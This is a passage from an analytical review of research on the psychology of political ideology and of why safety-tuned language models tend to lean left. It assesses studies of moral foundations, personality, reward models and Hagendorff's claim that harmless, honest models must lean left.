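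Some of that difference may come from the wording of the questions. The example for authority is nearly a political opinion about gender, so it would correlate with conservatism even if conservatives had no special respect for authority. The example for harm has a different problem, since a pacifist and an opponent of abortion could both strongly agree with it.

Much of the early evidence came from visitors to YourMorals.org, a website where people take moral questionnaires out of interest. Kivikangas and colleagues compared 192,870 of these visitors with 33,804 people from other samples and found that the website's data exaggerated the political differences. These differences held on average, but their strength varied between countries and between Black and White respondents.

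The questionnaire may not measure the same five foundations everywhere. Researchers check this by testing whether answers group together as the theory predicts, for instance whether answers to the loyalty items correlate more with one another than with answers to the purity items. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that a study in 27 countries failed to find the five groups. In most of those countries, the foundations overlapped too much to separate, according to *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*. Cultural distance isn't the only problem, since *Remapping the foundations of morality* reports that none of the existing models of the questionnaire fits the data well.

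These failures are stronger evidence against the questionnaire than against the theory, because people could have all five kinds of concern even if these 30 items measure them badly. A 2023 revision, tested in 19 countries, performs better. It replaces fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. The split matters for politics because someone who thinks everyone should get the same bonus and someone who thinks the best workers should get more both believe they are being fair.

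*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) supports part of the theory with a different kind of evidence. It surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries about how their altruism depends on their relationship to the person they are helping. People who distinguished less between strangers and those close to them were more likely to hold many left-wing views. This pattern resembles the difference in loyalty and doesn't depend on the questionnaire, but it too varied greatly between cultures.

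### Openness and conscientiousness

Personality research describes people on five broad traits, often called the Big Five, two of which have a well-known link with politics. People high in openness to experience, which includes curiosity and a taste for new ideas, tend to lean left, while people high in conscientiousness, which includes self-discipline and orderliness, tend to lean right.

Conservatism correlates only weakly with openness and conscientiousness. A meta-analysis of 232 samples with more than 575,000 people, summarised by Arceneaux and colleagues, found correlations of −0.145 with openness and 0.076 with conscientiousness. The 2003 figure for openness was −0.32, more than twice as large. One likely reason for the difference is that many earlier studies used students, among whom the links are stronger than in the general population.

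The traits also matter for different issues. *Tell Me Who You Vote for* reports that openness goes with liberal views on both social and economic questions, while conscientiousness is mainly related to views on social ones. If a third trait, agreeableness, predicts any political view, it predicts an economic one, support for redistribution.

Defenders of these links can reply that poor measurement makes them look weaker than they are. In an earlier meta-analysis of 73 studies, nine used a test that measures all five traits with only ten questions, and just two used the full 240-question version, as *Political Hearts of Darkness* notes. Random error in either measure lowers a correlation according to a simple formula:

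observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trait measure × reliability of politics measure)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. If reliability were 0.6 for openness and 0.8 for politics, a true correlation of −0.21 would appear as −0.145. The correction makes the link somewhat stronger but still modest.

Arceneaux and colleagues also combined openness and conscientiousness into one scale and examined its link with voting in the 2016 American election. A difference of one standard deviation on this scale went with a difference of about nine percentage points in support for Donald Trump. The personality gap between the most liberal Democrats and the most conservative Republicans is only half a standard deviation. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen one of these Democrats would be more open than a randomly chosen one of these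 Republicans about 64% of the time.

### Prejudice, and against whom

Psychologists have often reported that conservatives are more prejudiced than liberals, and have explained this by the same needs for order and security. In 2014, Mark Brandt and colleagues replied that the result depended on which groups researchers had asked about, and that most were groups people associate with the left. A survey will probably find more hostility among conservatives if it asks only about feminists and atheists, and more among liberals if it asks only about evangelical Christians and gun owners.

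According to Arceneaux and colleagues, studies with a wider range of groups suggest that liberals and conservatives are about equally biased. Brandt, Wetherell and Reyna extended the argument in *Liberals and conservatives can show similarities in negativity bias* (2014), concluding that both respond similarly to groups and information they find threatening.

Whether this refutes the original claim depends on what counts as prejudice. If it means disliking a group, the reply is strong. But many people would use the word for hostility based on ethnicity and not on opinions, and the two may be distributed differently. The paired statements in the Bowes study included the claims that Republicans are less tolerant of other ethnic groups and that Democrats are less tolerant of other political views. The rival researchers included only statements with at least some empirical support, so both claims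 could be true. Equal dislike also doesn't imply equal harm, because harm depends on the power of the people who feel the dislike and the position of the people they dislike.

### From a correlation to a change in one agent

These correlations don't show that changing a trait would change someone's politics. Growing up in a large city could make someone both more open and more left-wing, even if neither affected the other. Politics can also influence how people describe themselves. For example, someone who becomes a committed liberal may start to value open-mindedness and claim more of it.

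Studies that follow the same people over time are better suited to the question, and they give the theories little support. Arceneaux and colleagues report that changes in personality rarely go with changes in ideology. Some of the studies found that political views affected later answers about personality about as much as personality affected later political views. Childhood traits predicted adult politics in several American studies but not in a British one.

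Personality and politics both affect whether people answer surveys, so the two could seem linked among respondents even if they are unrelated in the population. Two unrelated diseases can seem linked among hospital patients for the same reason, because either one can put a person in hospital. Arceneaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 surveys of a population in which personality and politics were unrelated. When they kept only the people who were likely to take part, nearly 40% of the surveys showed a statistically significant link.

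Even if openness caused the whole correlation, its effect would be small. In the first survey by Bowes and colleagues, Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative), with a standard deviation of 26.6. Raising a person's openness by one standard deviation would then move them about 4 points to the left (0.145 × 26.6). According to Arceneaux and colleagues, a personality change that large is unlikely even over a lifetime.

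Two things can also be correlated one way across people and the opposite way within one person. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up will make more mistakes. To predict the effect of speeding up, one would have to change a typist's speed and count the errors rather than compare different typists.

The political effect of a change in a trait also depends on what causes the change. Travel, a university education or a move to a big city could each make someone more open, but each would also bring new friends, information and interests that might affect that person's politics. The effect would also depend on the society, because people learn partly from parties and the news which views belong together. The same wish for security goes with right-wing views on culture and often with left-wing views on the economy.

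## What the theories predict for safety-tuned models, and how the predictions fare

Some early chatbots produced extreme and intolerant messages within a day of their release, and companies have since worked hard to prevent offensive, racist and prejudiced output. Bodroža and colleagues used this history to predict the politics of language models. Their argument has three steps:

1. Tuning suppresses offensive and prejudiced content.
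2. Among people, conservatism goes with prejudice, a stronger perception of threat and greater acceptance of inequality.
3. Tuned models should therefore lean left.

The last step rests on the unstated assumption that when a model starts writing differently about social groups, its other political answers will shift in the same way that answers differ between two people who differ on that trait. But even for people, a correlation across individuals doesn't show what happens when one of them changes.

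Even if the assumption holds, the predicted lean is modest. If the correlation between prejudice and conservatism is 0.3, and tuning leaves a model two standard deviations less prejudiced than the average person, the model's politics should be 0.6 standard deviations left of average. About 27% of people would still be further left.

### Three questions, asked twice

To test the prediction, the researchers gave seven models a set of psychological questionnaires twice, five days apart. They told each model to "pretend you are a human", without saying what kind. GPT-3 answered the questionnaires in December 2022 and the other six models in June 2024. All seven are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

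Only three of the questions were about politics. The models placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for economic left and right, progressive and conservative views, and the importance of religion. The political score was the average of the three, and higher scores were more conservative. In the human sample that Bodroža and colleagues used for comparison, the mean was 4.89 and the standard deviation was 2.31. The last column of the table gives the agreement (kappa) between the two occasions.

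| Model | Political score | Distance from the human mean, in standard deviations | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 5.00 | 0.05 right | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.67 | 0.53 left | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 3.00 | 0.82 left | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 3.34 | 0.67 left | 0.86 |
| Gemini | 4.00 | 0.39 left | −0.29 |
| Llama 3 | 3.50 | 0.60 left | 0.80 |
| Mixtral | 4.84 | 0.02 left | 0.00 |

The researchers counted a difference between models and people as significant only if it exceeded one standard deviation, and none did. They concluded that the models were politically average and that some, such as GPT-3.5, even seemed centre-right. The centre-right claim doesn't fit their own scores. GPT-3.5 was more than a point to the left of the human mean, and all seven models were to the left of the scale's midpoint of 6.

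The threshold was also too strict to test the prediction. With a correlation of 0.3, a model would have to be 3.3 standard deviations less prejudiced than the average person for its politics to reach the threshold. So the result doesn't refute the prediction. Of the four models with stable answers, all but GPT-3 were between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations to the left, which gives the prediction some support.

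This support is weak, because each kappa is computed from only three pairs of answers and one of the three questions was about religion. A model that rated religion very unimportant (1) and chose the midpoint on both political questions would score 4.33, which is to the left of the human mean even though the model expressed no political preference.

### Other theories, other predictions

Safety tuning changes how a model writes about social groups, and it also leads the model to warn people about dangers, object to cruelty and unfairness, and be polite and diligent. Psychologists have linked similar traits in people to their politics, so each change suggests a separate prediction about the model's political leanings.

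| What tuning is supposed to change | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Less prejudice and less acceptance of inequality | Left | Progressive |
| More sensitivity to threat | Neutral or left | Conservative |
| More concern with harm and fairness | Left | Progressive |
| More conscientiousness and agreeableness | Slightly left | Slightly conservative |
| **Measured lean of most tuned models** | **Left** | **Progressive** |

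Of these predictions, Bodroža and colleagues made only the one about prejudice and inequality. The others were derived from the human evidence, though two papers come close to making the one about harm and fairness. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, expected models to give less weight than the public does to loyalty, authority and purity. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, suggest a commercial reason: appeals to care and fairness are the safest moral language for a company's product because they are the least likely to provoke a backlash.

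The prediction about threat wrongly implies that safety-tuned models will lean conservative on the social axis. A model that treated every request as a possible danger would resemble people who value security, who tend to be culturally conservative. One could argue that a tuned model's caution is nothing like fear, since it consists mostly of refusals and warnings, but this would mean giving up the analogy with people, which the prediction about prejudice also needs.

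The personality prediction is too weak to explain the lean. GPT-4o scored 1.0 standard deviations above people on conscientiousness and 0.4 above them on openness in the questionnaires that Bodroža and colleagues used. Multiplying these differences by the human correlations with conservatism (0.076 for conscientiousness and −0.145 for openness) gives shifts of 0.08 standard deviations to the right and 0.06 to the left. If the two effects add up, GPT-4o should be 0.05 points to the right of people on the 11-point scale, but it was 1.55 points to the left.

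### Moral judgments

To see whether models have the moral priorities of liberals, Kirgis gave 21 models from six companies 116 short scenarios. In most of them, someone breaks one moral rule. For example, a teenage boy violates care by chuckling at an amputee on the subway, and an employee violates loyalty by joking with competitors about how badly his company did. The models rated each act from 0 to 4 for how wrong it was, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

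On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. The largest gap was on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. A general tendency to judge harshly could not produce gaps in both directions, so this is fairly good evidence that the models' priorities differ from the public's in a liberal direction.

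At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. Models from the same company also tended to resemble one another. Kirgis notes that tuning could explain this similarity, but companies also differ in their pretraining data, and the study included no base models.

The low loyalty ratings may have a simpler explanation. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly. A model trained to be honest might therefore excuse someone who embarrasses his own side, whatever it had learned about groups.

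The pattern across models also fits moral foundations theory only partly. Ratings of loyalty, authority and purity rose and fell together, as the theory predicts. Ratings of care, however, were strongly related to ratings of authority and purity but not to ratings of fairness, the other foundation that liberals stress. Perhaps training against toxic output makes a model stricter about cruelty, disobedience and disgusting acts.

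A study that used agree-or-disagree items seems to suggest the opposite. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) gave four models moral statements from the 2009 study that compared liberals and conservatives. One model was a version of Vicuna without the usual safeguards, so the pooled results don't cover only safety-tuned models. The table shows how much more strongly, on a six-point scale, the models agreed with the statements than each group of people did.

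| Foundation | Models compared with liberals | Models compared with conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | +0.18 | +0.73 |
| Fairness | +0.29 | +0.97 |
| Loyalty | +0.95 | +0.66 |
| Authority | +1.30 | +0.48 |
| Purity | +1.70 | +0.65 |
| Average | +0.88 | +0.70 |

The models agreed more than either group did on every foundation. They were closer to liberals on harm and fairness, and closer to conservatives on the other three. Subtracting each column's average removes the general tendency to agree. The models' profile then differs from the conservatives' by at most 0.3 points on any foundation, but from the liberals' by up to 0.8.

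That result could reflect either conservative leanings or a habit of agreeing, and the questionnaire can't distinguish the two. A model that agrees with every item scores high on all five foundations, and moral foundations theory describes conservatives as people who give all five similar weight. Kirgis's ratings of particular acts are better evidence because they don't have this problem.

Asking models directly is even less informative. When Neuman and colleagues asked seven models to rank the five foundations by importance, all of them put care first and fairness second. Four put purity third, and three put loyalty there. The models' training data probably included a great deal about moral foundations theory, and a ranking of five abstract words doesn't show how they would judge a case.

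### Giving a model a moral outlook

All of these studies compare models with people. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead changed models' moral outlook and measured the effect on their politics in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*. They showed 12 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, a completed moral questionnaire and told each model that the answers described its own moral orientation. The answers endorsed a value in one condition and rejected it in the other. The models then took the Political Compass Test.

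The table gives the average difference between endorsing and rejecting each value. Positive numbers mean a move towards the economic right or the authoritarian end of the social axis.

| Value | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 |
| Security | +0.91 | +4.89 |
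| Utilitarianism | +2.35 | +1.95 |

Endorsing moral foundations moved the models, on average, in the directions expected from human studies, but not every model moved that way. For example, endorsing care moved only about three quarters of the models towards the libertarian end of the social axis.

Part of the result is unsurprising because some of the questionnaires contain political opinions. One fairness item is the claim that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing, so telling a model that it agrees already gives it a view on economics. But the shifts were similar when the researchers dropped the questionnaire and told the model only that it strongly endorsed or rejected fairness (−6.54 and −4.26), so the wording of the items can't explain all of the result.

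The results for security bear on the prediction about threat. Endorsing security moved the models almost five points in the authoritarian direction, with little change on economics. When the prompt only named the value, the social shift was similar (+4.35), but the models also moved left on economics (−1.88). This resembles the human pattern across 51 countries, where people who valued security were culturally conservative but often wanted more economic protection. Safety-tuned models aren't culturally conservative, which suggests that safety tuning doesn't work like a strong need for security.

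Care and loyalty are harder to separate. Models told to endorse care averaged −4.80 on the economic axis and −4.00 on the social axis. Models told to reject loyalty averaged −3.60 and −4.21. The conversational models in Rozado's 2024 study, which had no moral instructions, averaged −3.7 and −4.2. The two studies used different models, so the close match with rejecting loyalty may be a coincidence. But ordinary tuned models answer the test roughly as if they had been told to endorse care or reject loyalty, and we can't tell from their political scores which description fits better.

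The shift for utilitarianism contradicts one of Kirgis's expectations, that more capable models would become both more utilitarian and more left-leaning. The dilemmas that Yuan's team used may explain the contradiction. In one, a police chief can torture a kidnapper to save a child, and the utilitarian answer is to do it. Someone who accepts torture in an emergency will probably also accept other strong uses of state power.

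Yuan and colleagues also gave the utilitarian dilemmas and the political test to 100 people. Those who mostly chose the utilitarian option scored 0.77 points further right on economics and 1.86 points more authoritarian than those who mostly rejected it. The models shifted in the same direction, but about three times as far on economics. The comparison isn't quite fair because the people only had to lean one way, while the models were told to be consistent. The researchers did not make a similar comparison with people for security or the five moral foundations.

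### A dozen scales, before and after tuning

Bodroža's argument is about what tuning changes, so a good test would measure a model's prejudice and acceptance of inequality before and after tuning. Neuman's team did this for one small model as part of a wider study.

In the wider study, seven models answered a dozen ideology scales and estimated how a typical politically active American would answer. GPT-4o answered to the left of its estimate by 34% of the scales' range, and DeepSeek R1 by 15%. The average was 13%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no measurable lean. A model's guess about Americans is a poor benchmark, but the researchers report that using the scales' midpoints instead would give almost the same results.

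They then compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows eight of the twelve scales, with changes as a percentage of each scale's range. Negative numbers mean tuning moved the model left.

| Scale | Change after tuning |
|---|---|
| Sexism | −95% |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | −43% |
| Belief that the economic system is fair | −22% |
| Belief that society in general is fair | −8% |
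| Preference for hierarchy between groups | −2% |
| Pew's ten-item index of political views | 0% |
| Party identification | +14% |
| Empathy | +33% |
| Average of all 12 scales | −11% |

The large drop in sexism fits the first step of Bodroža's argument. The next step has less support, because the preference for hierarchy, the most direct measure of acceptance of inequality, hardly changed. The average also depends heavily on two scales. It is −3% without sexism, and +1% if right-wing authoritarianism is also excluded. On this evidence, tuning changed the attitudes that safety data address most directly and had little effect on the rest of the model's politics.

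But the base model's answers were too strange to support a firm conclusion. It strongly agreed with every item on the sexism scale and scored 68 out of 72 on authoritarianism, yet got the most liberal score possible on Pew's index. Few people would hold all these views. The model may have been agreeing with statements, or picking options by position, without much regard to their content. Aldahoul compared three other base models with their tuned versions, checked for effects of option order, and found clear shifts to the left on ordinary policy questions.

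The researchers also asked the seven models how much fine-tuning had changed their own scores, and the average answer was again 11%. The match is probably a coincidence, because a model has no record of how each stage of training changed it, and most of Llama's 11% came from the sexism scale. The researchers, however, treat the match as support for the models' estimates.

### Why a correct prediction proves little

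Most tuned models lean left, as Bodroža and colleagues predicted. But the researchers already knew of four studies that had found progressive views in ChatGPT, and they cited these in support of the prediction. When researchers know the result in advance, they can pick whichever theory fits it. At least two theories fit here, since lower prejudice and greater concern with harm and fairness lead to the same prediction on both axes.

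The way researchers measure the traits also creates problems. The authoritarianism scale includes a statement that the country needs a mighty leader to destroy radical new ways and sinfulness. Agreeing with it expresses a political opinion as much as a trait, so a model that learns to reject such statements will look both less authoritarian and less right-wing. The resulting link between trait and politics would come from the overlap between the scales. For other traits, models may recognise the trait being measured and give the agreeable answer, as Song and colleagues pointed out.

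The most serious difficulty is that models can learn from text which traits and opinions go together in people, without having the motives that connect them. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, show how much models know about these patterns. They asked six models to predict how Democrats and Republicans would answer a moral foundations questionnaire and ten policy questions, and compared the predictions with real answers. They measured exaggeration with a number γ:

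predicted Republican average = R + γ(R − D)

Here R and D are the real averages for Republicans and Democrats. A γ of 0 means the prediction is accurate, and a positive γ means it exaggerates the difference. If Republicans average 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3.5, a γ of 0.44 puts Republicans at 4.94. People's predictions on policy typically had that γ. GPT-4's was 0.89, which would put Republicans at 5.39, and the other models ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. On the moral questionnaire the values were lower, from −0.33 to 0.90, and only Llama 3 8B was below zero.

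So most of the models had learned both the real connection between morals and party and a stereotyped version of it. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found a similar exaggeration when models answered as invented conservatives with detailed biographies. These invented conservatives supported authority and purity far more strongly than real conservatives did.

This suggests another explanation for the lean. Tuning trains a model to write considerate, careful answers that avoid prejudice. In the pretraining text, people who write like that may more often hold progressive views, so tuning would also make the model more likely to produce those views, even if it has nothing like a human dislike of inequality. This could also explain why the GPT-4.1 models trained on right-leaning economics became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road, which no theory of political motives would predict.

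Training models on unusual combinations of traits and politics could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could write answers that welcome refugees and condemn racism, but in the voice of a devout conservative who works for a church charity. If reducing prejudice moves a model left, training on these answers should still move it left. If the shift instead comes from associations the model picked up from text, the model should move left much less, and might move right.

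Training a version of Olmo 3 with safety prompts only about weapons and malware, proposed earlier as a test of safety tuning, would also help distinguish these predictions, because it would make the model more cautious without teaching it anything about social groups. The prediction about threat implies that the model would become more culturally conservative, the one about harm that it would move to the left, and the one about prejudice that it would not change. No one seems to have run either experiment.

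## The argument that a harmless and honest model must lean left

Bodroža and colleagues predicted a left lean from findings about people, and tests could have proved them wrong. In 2025, Hagendorff, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, made a stronger claim: that models trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias". If that is right, companies have to choose between an aligned model and a politically neutral one. The argument has six steps:

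1. Alignment trains models to be harmless and honest.
2. Training for harmlessness favours the values of avoiding harm and treating people fairly.
3. Those values are more central to the left than to the right.
4. Training for honesty makes models follow evidence that people on the right reject more often.
5. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left.
6. Anyone who calls this lean a defect is therefore arguing against alignment.

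The first premise is true but leaves out helpfulness, the third aim of alignment. A helpful assistant writes the speech a conservative user asks for, and writes it as well as it would write the opposing one. Hagendorff mentions helpfulness but gives it no role in the argument, although of the three aims it most directly requires a model to treat left and right alike.

### What counts as harm

Hagendorff supports the second and third premises by pointing to rules against hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which rest on ideas of inclusion that progressives stress. Conservatives also value authority, loyalty and purity, but no major company instructs its models to honour those values.

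The word "harm" has two meanings in this argument. Askell and colleagues define a harmless assistant as one that refuses to help with dangerous acts and doesn't insult people, while a harmless policy leaves few people worse off. Companies train models to be harmless in the first sense, and a model could refuse to explain nerve agents, never use a slur, and still have no view on corporate tax. Training it to behave well might also change its policy opinions, since narrow training sometimes has broader effects, but that depends on the model and the data.

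Even a model that cared about harmful policies would not have to agree with the left, because both sides appeal to harm.

| Issue | A harm the left often stresses | A harm the right often stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Women forced to continue a pregnancy | The death of the fetus |
| Guns | Mass shootings | Victims who can't defend themselves |
| Immigration | Families split by deportation | Crime, or lower wages for local workers |
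| Death penalty | The execution of innocent people | Murders that executions might deter |
| Climate | Floods and heatwaves | Lost jobs and expensive energy |

An instruction to avoid harm doesn't determine which column matters more. Choosing requires deciding who counts, how likely each harm is, and how to weigh a small harm to many people against a large harm to a few. If a model nearly always picks the left column, those judgments came from its raters or its training text rather than from the instruction.

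Some of the values that Hagendorff treats as alternatives to harm avoidance also protect people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the authority foundation as valuing good leadership, duty and social order, and the loyalty foundation as valuing strong group bonds and condemning betrayal. People suffer from disorder in a neighbourhood without effective policing, and soldiers may die if their comrades desert them. A conservative can therefore defend authority and loyalty as ways of preventing harm. Purity is harder to defend this way, because the typical purity violation hurts nobody.

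The evidence on liberty also fits the argument poorly. Hagendorff lists free speech among the conservative values that alignment leaves out or plays down, but Kirgis, who counts liberty as a sixth moral foundation, found that models judged violations of it more harshly than Americans did. The third premise is also weaker than it sounds, since surveys show that the left and right differ little in their concern about harm.

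### What left-wing and right-wing governments do

Hagendorff also argues that left-leaning policies tend to be preferable for anyone who gives priority to avoiding harm. Part of the evidence is about personality, where larger studies have since found much weaker links. The rest is about governments. According to the studies that Hagendorff cites:

- right-wing governments are more militarised, and a change from a left-wing to a right-wing leader makes a country more likely to start an international conflict;
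- Republican dominance in the United States goes with higher carbon dioxide emissions;
- left-wing governments spend more per school pupil and do more to reduce inequality;
- people live longer under liberal governments in the United States.

The finding about conflict is the most relevant, because people of most political views regard starting a war as a serious harm. Several of the others don't measure harm directly. School spending is a cost, and what matters is how much pupils learn. The left values lower inequality more than the right does, so counting it as a benefit assumes part of the conclusion. Life expectancy is clearly important, but American states also differ in wealth, education and smoking, whose effects are hard to separate from the effect of government.

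The choice of outcomes matters just as much, because ranking governments by economic growth, inflation, crime or freedom of speech might produce a different order. The list also omits communist governments, under which tens of millions of people died in famines. Hagendorff acknowledges that there are no universal patterns and calls the evidence on emissions tentative. The studies may give some voters a reason to prefer the left on particular issues, but they are too selective to support a general moral ranking.

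### Evidence that either side may dislike

The fourth premise is correct about Hagendorff's two examples, denial of climate change and of vaccine efficacy. But Hagendorff considers no facts that are uncomfortable for the left. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, for instance, and most economists think that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. Whether honesty moves a model left overall depends on how often the evidence favours each side on the questions asked.

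*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this for economics. The study started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each about whether one thing raises or lowers another. Four language models judged what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. For example, a supporter of free markets would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while a supporter of intervention might expect it to sustain employment. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, and the published result matched one of them in 878 of those cases.

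The result matched the interventionist expectation 507 times and the free-market one 371 times. If these papers are a fair guide to the truth, an honest model should agree with free-market economists on 42% of the questions, which would be a mild lean at most. By comparison, only about 18% of the typical model's answers to the American election survey were conservative, although that survey's questions were about what governments should do rather than what their policies cause.

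Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the findings. On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the evidence favoured intervention and 59.8% of the time when it favoured markets. Seventeen of the 20 were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention. The gap was largest in health care, at 20.2 percentage points, and was only 1.0 points in trade. The researchers conclude that the models have a systematic ideological bias.

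The gap is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the two groups of findings differ in size. Error rates of about 30% on 507 findings and about 40% on 371 findings both come to roughly 150 mistakes. A model that had learned how often each side turns out to be right, and guessed accordingly when unsure, would produce the same pattern. Of the models' predictions that matched one of the two expectations, 59.5% matched the interventionist one, compared with 57.7% of the published results. When the researchers compared equal numbers of findings of similar difficulty, the gap shrank only to 9.5 points. This doesn't rule out the same explanation, since a model would guess the same way on the smaller set.

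In economics, the more accurate models tilted less towards intervention, which is a more useful result for assessing Hagendorff's argument. The gap averaged 8.5 points for commercial models and 14.2 points for open ones, which made more mistakes overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when the evidence favoured markets.

### Reward models that learned to prefer the truth

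Hagendorff's main evidence that honesty itself causes a left lean comes from Fulay and colleagues. They trained reward models to score true statements higher than false ones, using three sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, and four datasets: school science, claims from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and obvious everyday facts. They then had the 12 resulting models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

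In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements received higher average scores, and the larger models usually leaned further left. This is surprising because only about 2% of the misconception questions and less than 1% of the other training data had political content, and the researchers had removed what they found.

The table shows the lean on eight topics, calculated by adding each topic's coefficient in the paper's regression to the overall effect. Negative numbers mean higher scores for left-leaning statements. The last column covers reward models that other developers had already trained on ordinary preference data. The two columns may use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

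| Topic | Trained on truth | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Health care | +0.02 | −0.54 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

Hagendorff suggests that truthful models lean left because they accept the scientific consensus on matters such as climate and public health, but the figures don't fit this explanation well. The truth-trained models leaned left more than three times as strongly on labour unions as on climate change, and no scientific consensus settles how powerful unions should be. On health care, the closest topic to public health, they leaned very slightly right. Only the models trained on preferences leaned left most strongly on climate.

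Fulay and colleagues could not find the cause of the left lean. To check whether true statements and left-leaning statements use similar phrases, they trained a crude model that used only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean for the everyday facts but not for the other three datasets. GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may have made the left-leaning ones sound more reasonable. The researchers warn that generated text can introduce such biases.

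Later work supports the finding about size. *Large Means Left* reports that, on a German election quiz, its measure of left-leaning bias averaged 14% for models with 32 billion parameters and 22% for larger ones. But larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides honesty, so this doesn't show that truthfulness moves a model left. Fulay's experiment remains the most direct evidence for the fourth premise, but it tested small reward models, which score text rather than answer questions.

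### From "tends to" to "must"

Even if all four premises were true, they would support only a tendency. If harm avoidance is more central to the left and denial of evidence is more common on the right, a harmless and honest model will probably agree with the left more often. To show that such a model must lean left, Hagendorff would have to show that a conservative one could not be harmless and honest. Many people favour low taxes and strict immigration rules, accept climate science and treat everyone decently, and a model could in principle answer as they would.

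Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Hagendorff, but several studies bear on whether a harmless and honest model must lean left. Tam, whose tuned model wrote balanced text, argues that a forced-choice test can't distinguish a preference for liberal policies from default answers that happen to be liberal on those questions. Hagendorff could answer that balanced text hides a lean, which is true of some models, but that would limit the claim to what aligned models do when they have to choose, rather than everything they write.

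In real conversations, models tend to lean left. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models 1,019 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. Three judge models classified the answers as liberal, conservative or neutral.

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
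| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |

Most answers were neutral, and the rest were liberal more often than conservative. The judges agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.38), so the exact percentages are uncertain. Mistral's liberal answers exceeded its conservative ones by 23.5 percentage points and Grok's by only 7.1, which suggests that developers' choices affect the size of the lean.

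A model's measured leaning also depends on the kind of question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models leaned left on the general questions of the Swiss smartvote questionnaire, but when they voted on 48 Swiss referendums, most agreed best with parties of the centre and centre-right. Some of this may have little to do with politics. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 and rejected progressive and conservative proposals about equally, so it was mostly voting against change. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 97.9% of the votes, which is so high that the model may have memorized some of the results.

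Luca Rettenberger, whose team tested models on the German Wahl-O-Mat, gave *Communications of the ACM* a simpler explanation for the tendency. He said that companies typically train models to be as uncontroversial as possible, and that right-leaning views are often more contentious. If he is right, the lean depends on which views are controversial in a particular society. In a country where left-wing views are more controversial, the same training could produce a right-leaning model that is just as harmless and honest.

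### Demands for neutrality

The last step of Hagendorff's argument is aimed at researchers and companies, including Meta, that treat a left lean as a fault. Hagendorff quotes Meta's 2025 statement about its newest Llama models, which said that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics. Meta's goal was to remove bias and make sure Llama could "articulate both sides of a contentious issue".

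A model can explain both sides of a tax dispute and still refuse to write racist abuse or repeat myths about vaccines. Hagendorff replies that genuine neutrality implies moral relativism or indifference to harm. That would be true of a model neutral about everything, including whether to help a stalker, but Meta's statement concerned contentious issues. People can object to a lean on tax rates without objecting to alignment, unless taking sides on tax is part of being harmless, and Hagendorff doesn't show that it is.

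The US government has gone further by making neutrality a condition of its contracts. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July, covers language models that federal agencies buy. Harper (2026) quotes its two principles in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful, to prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

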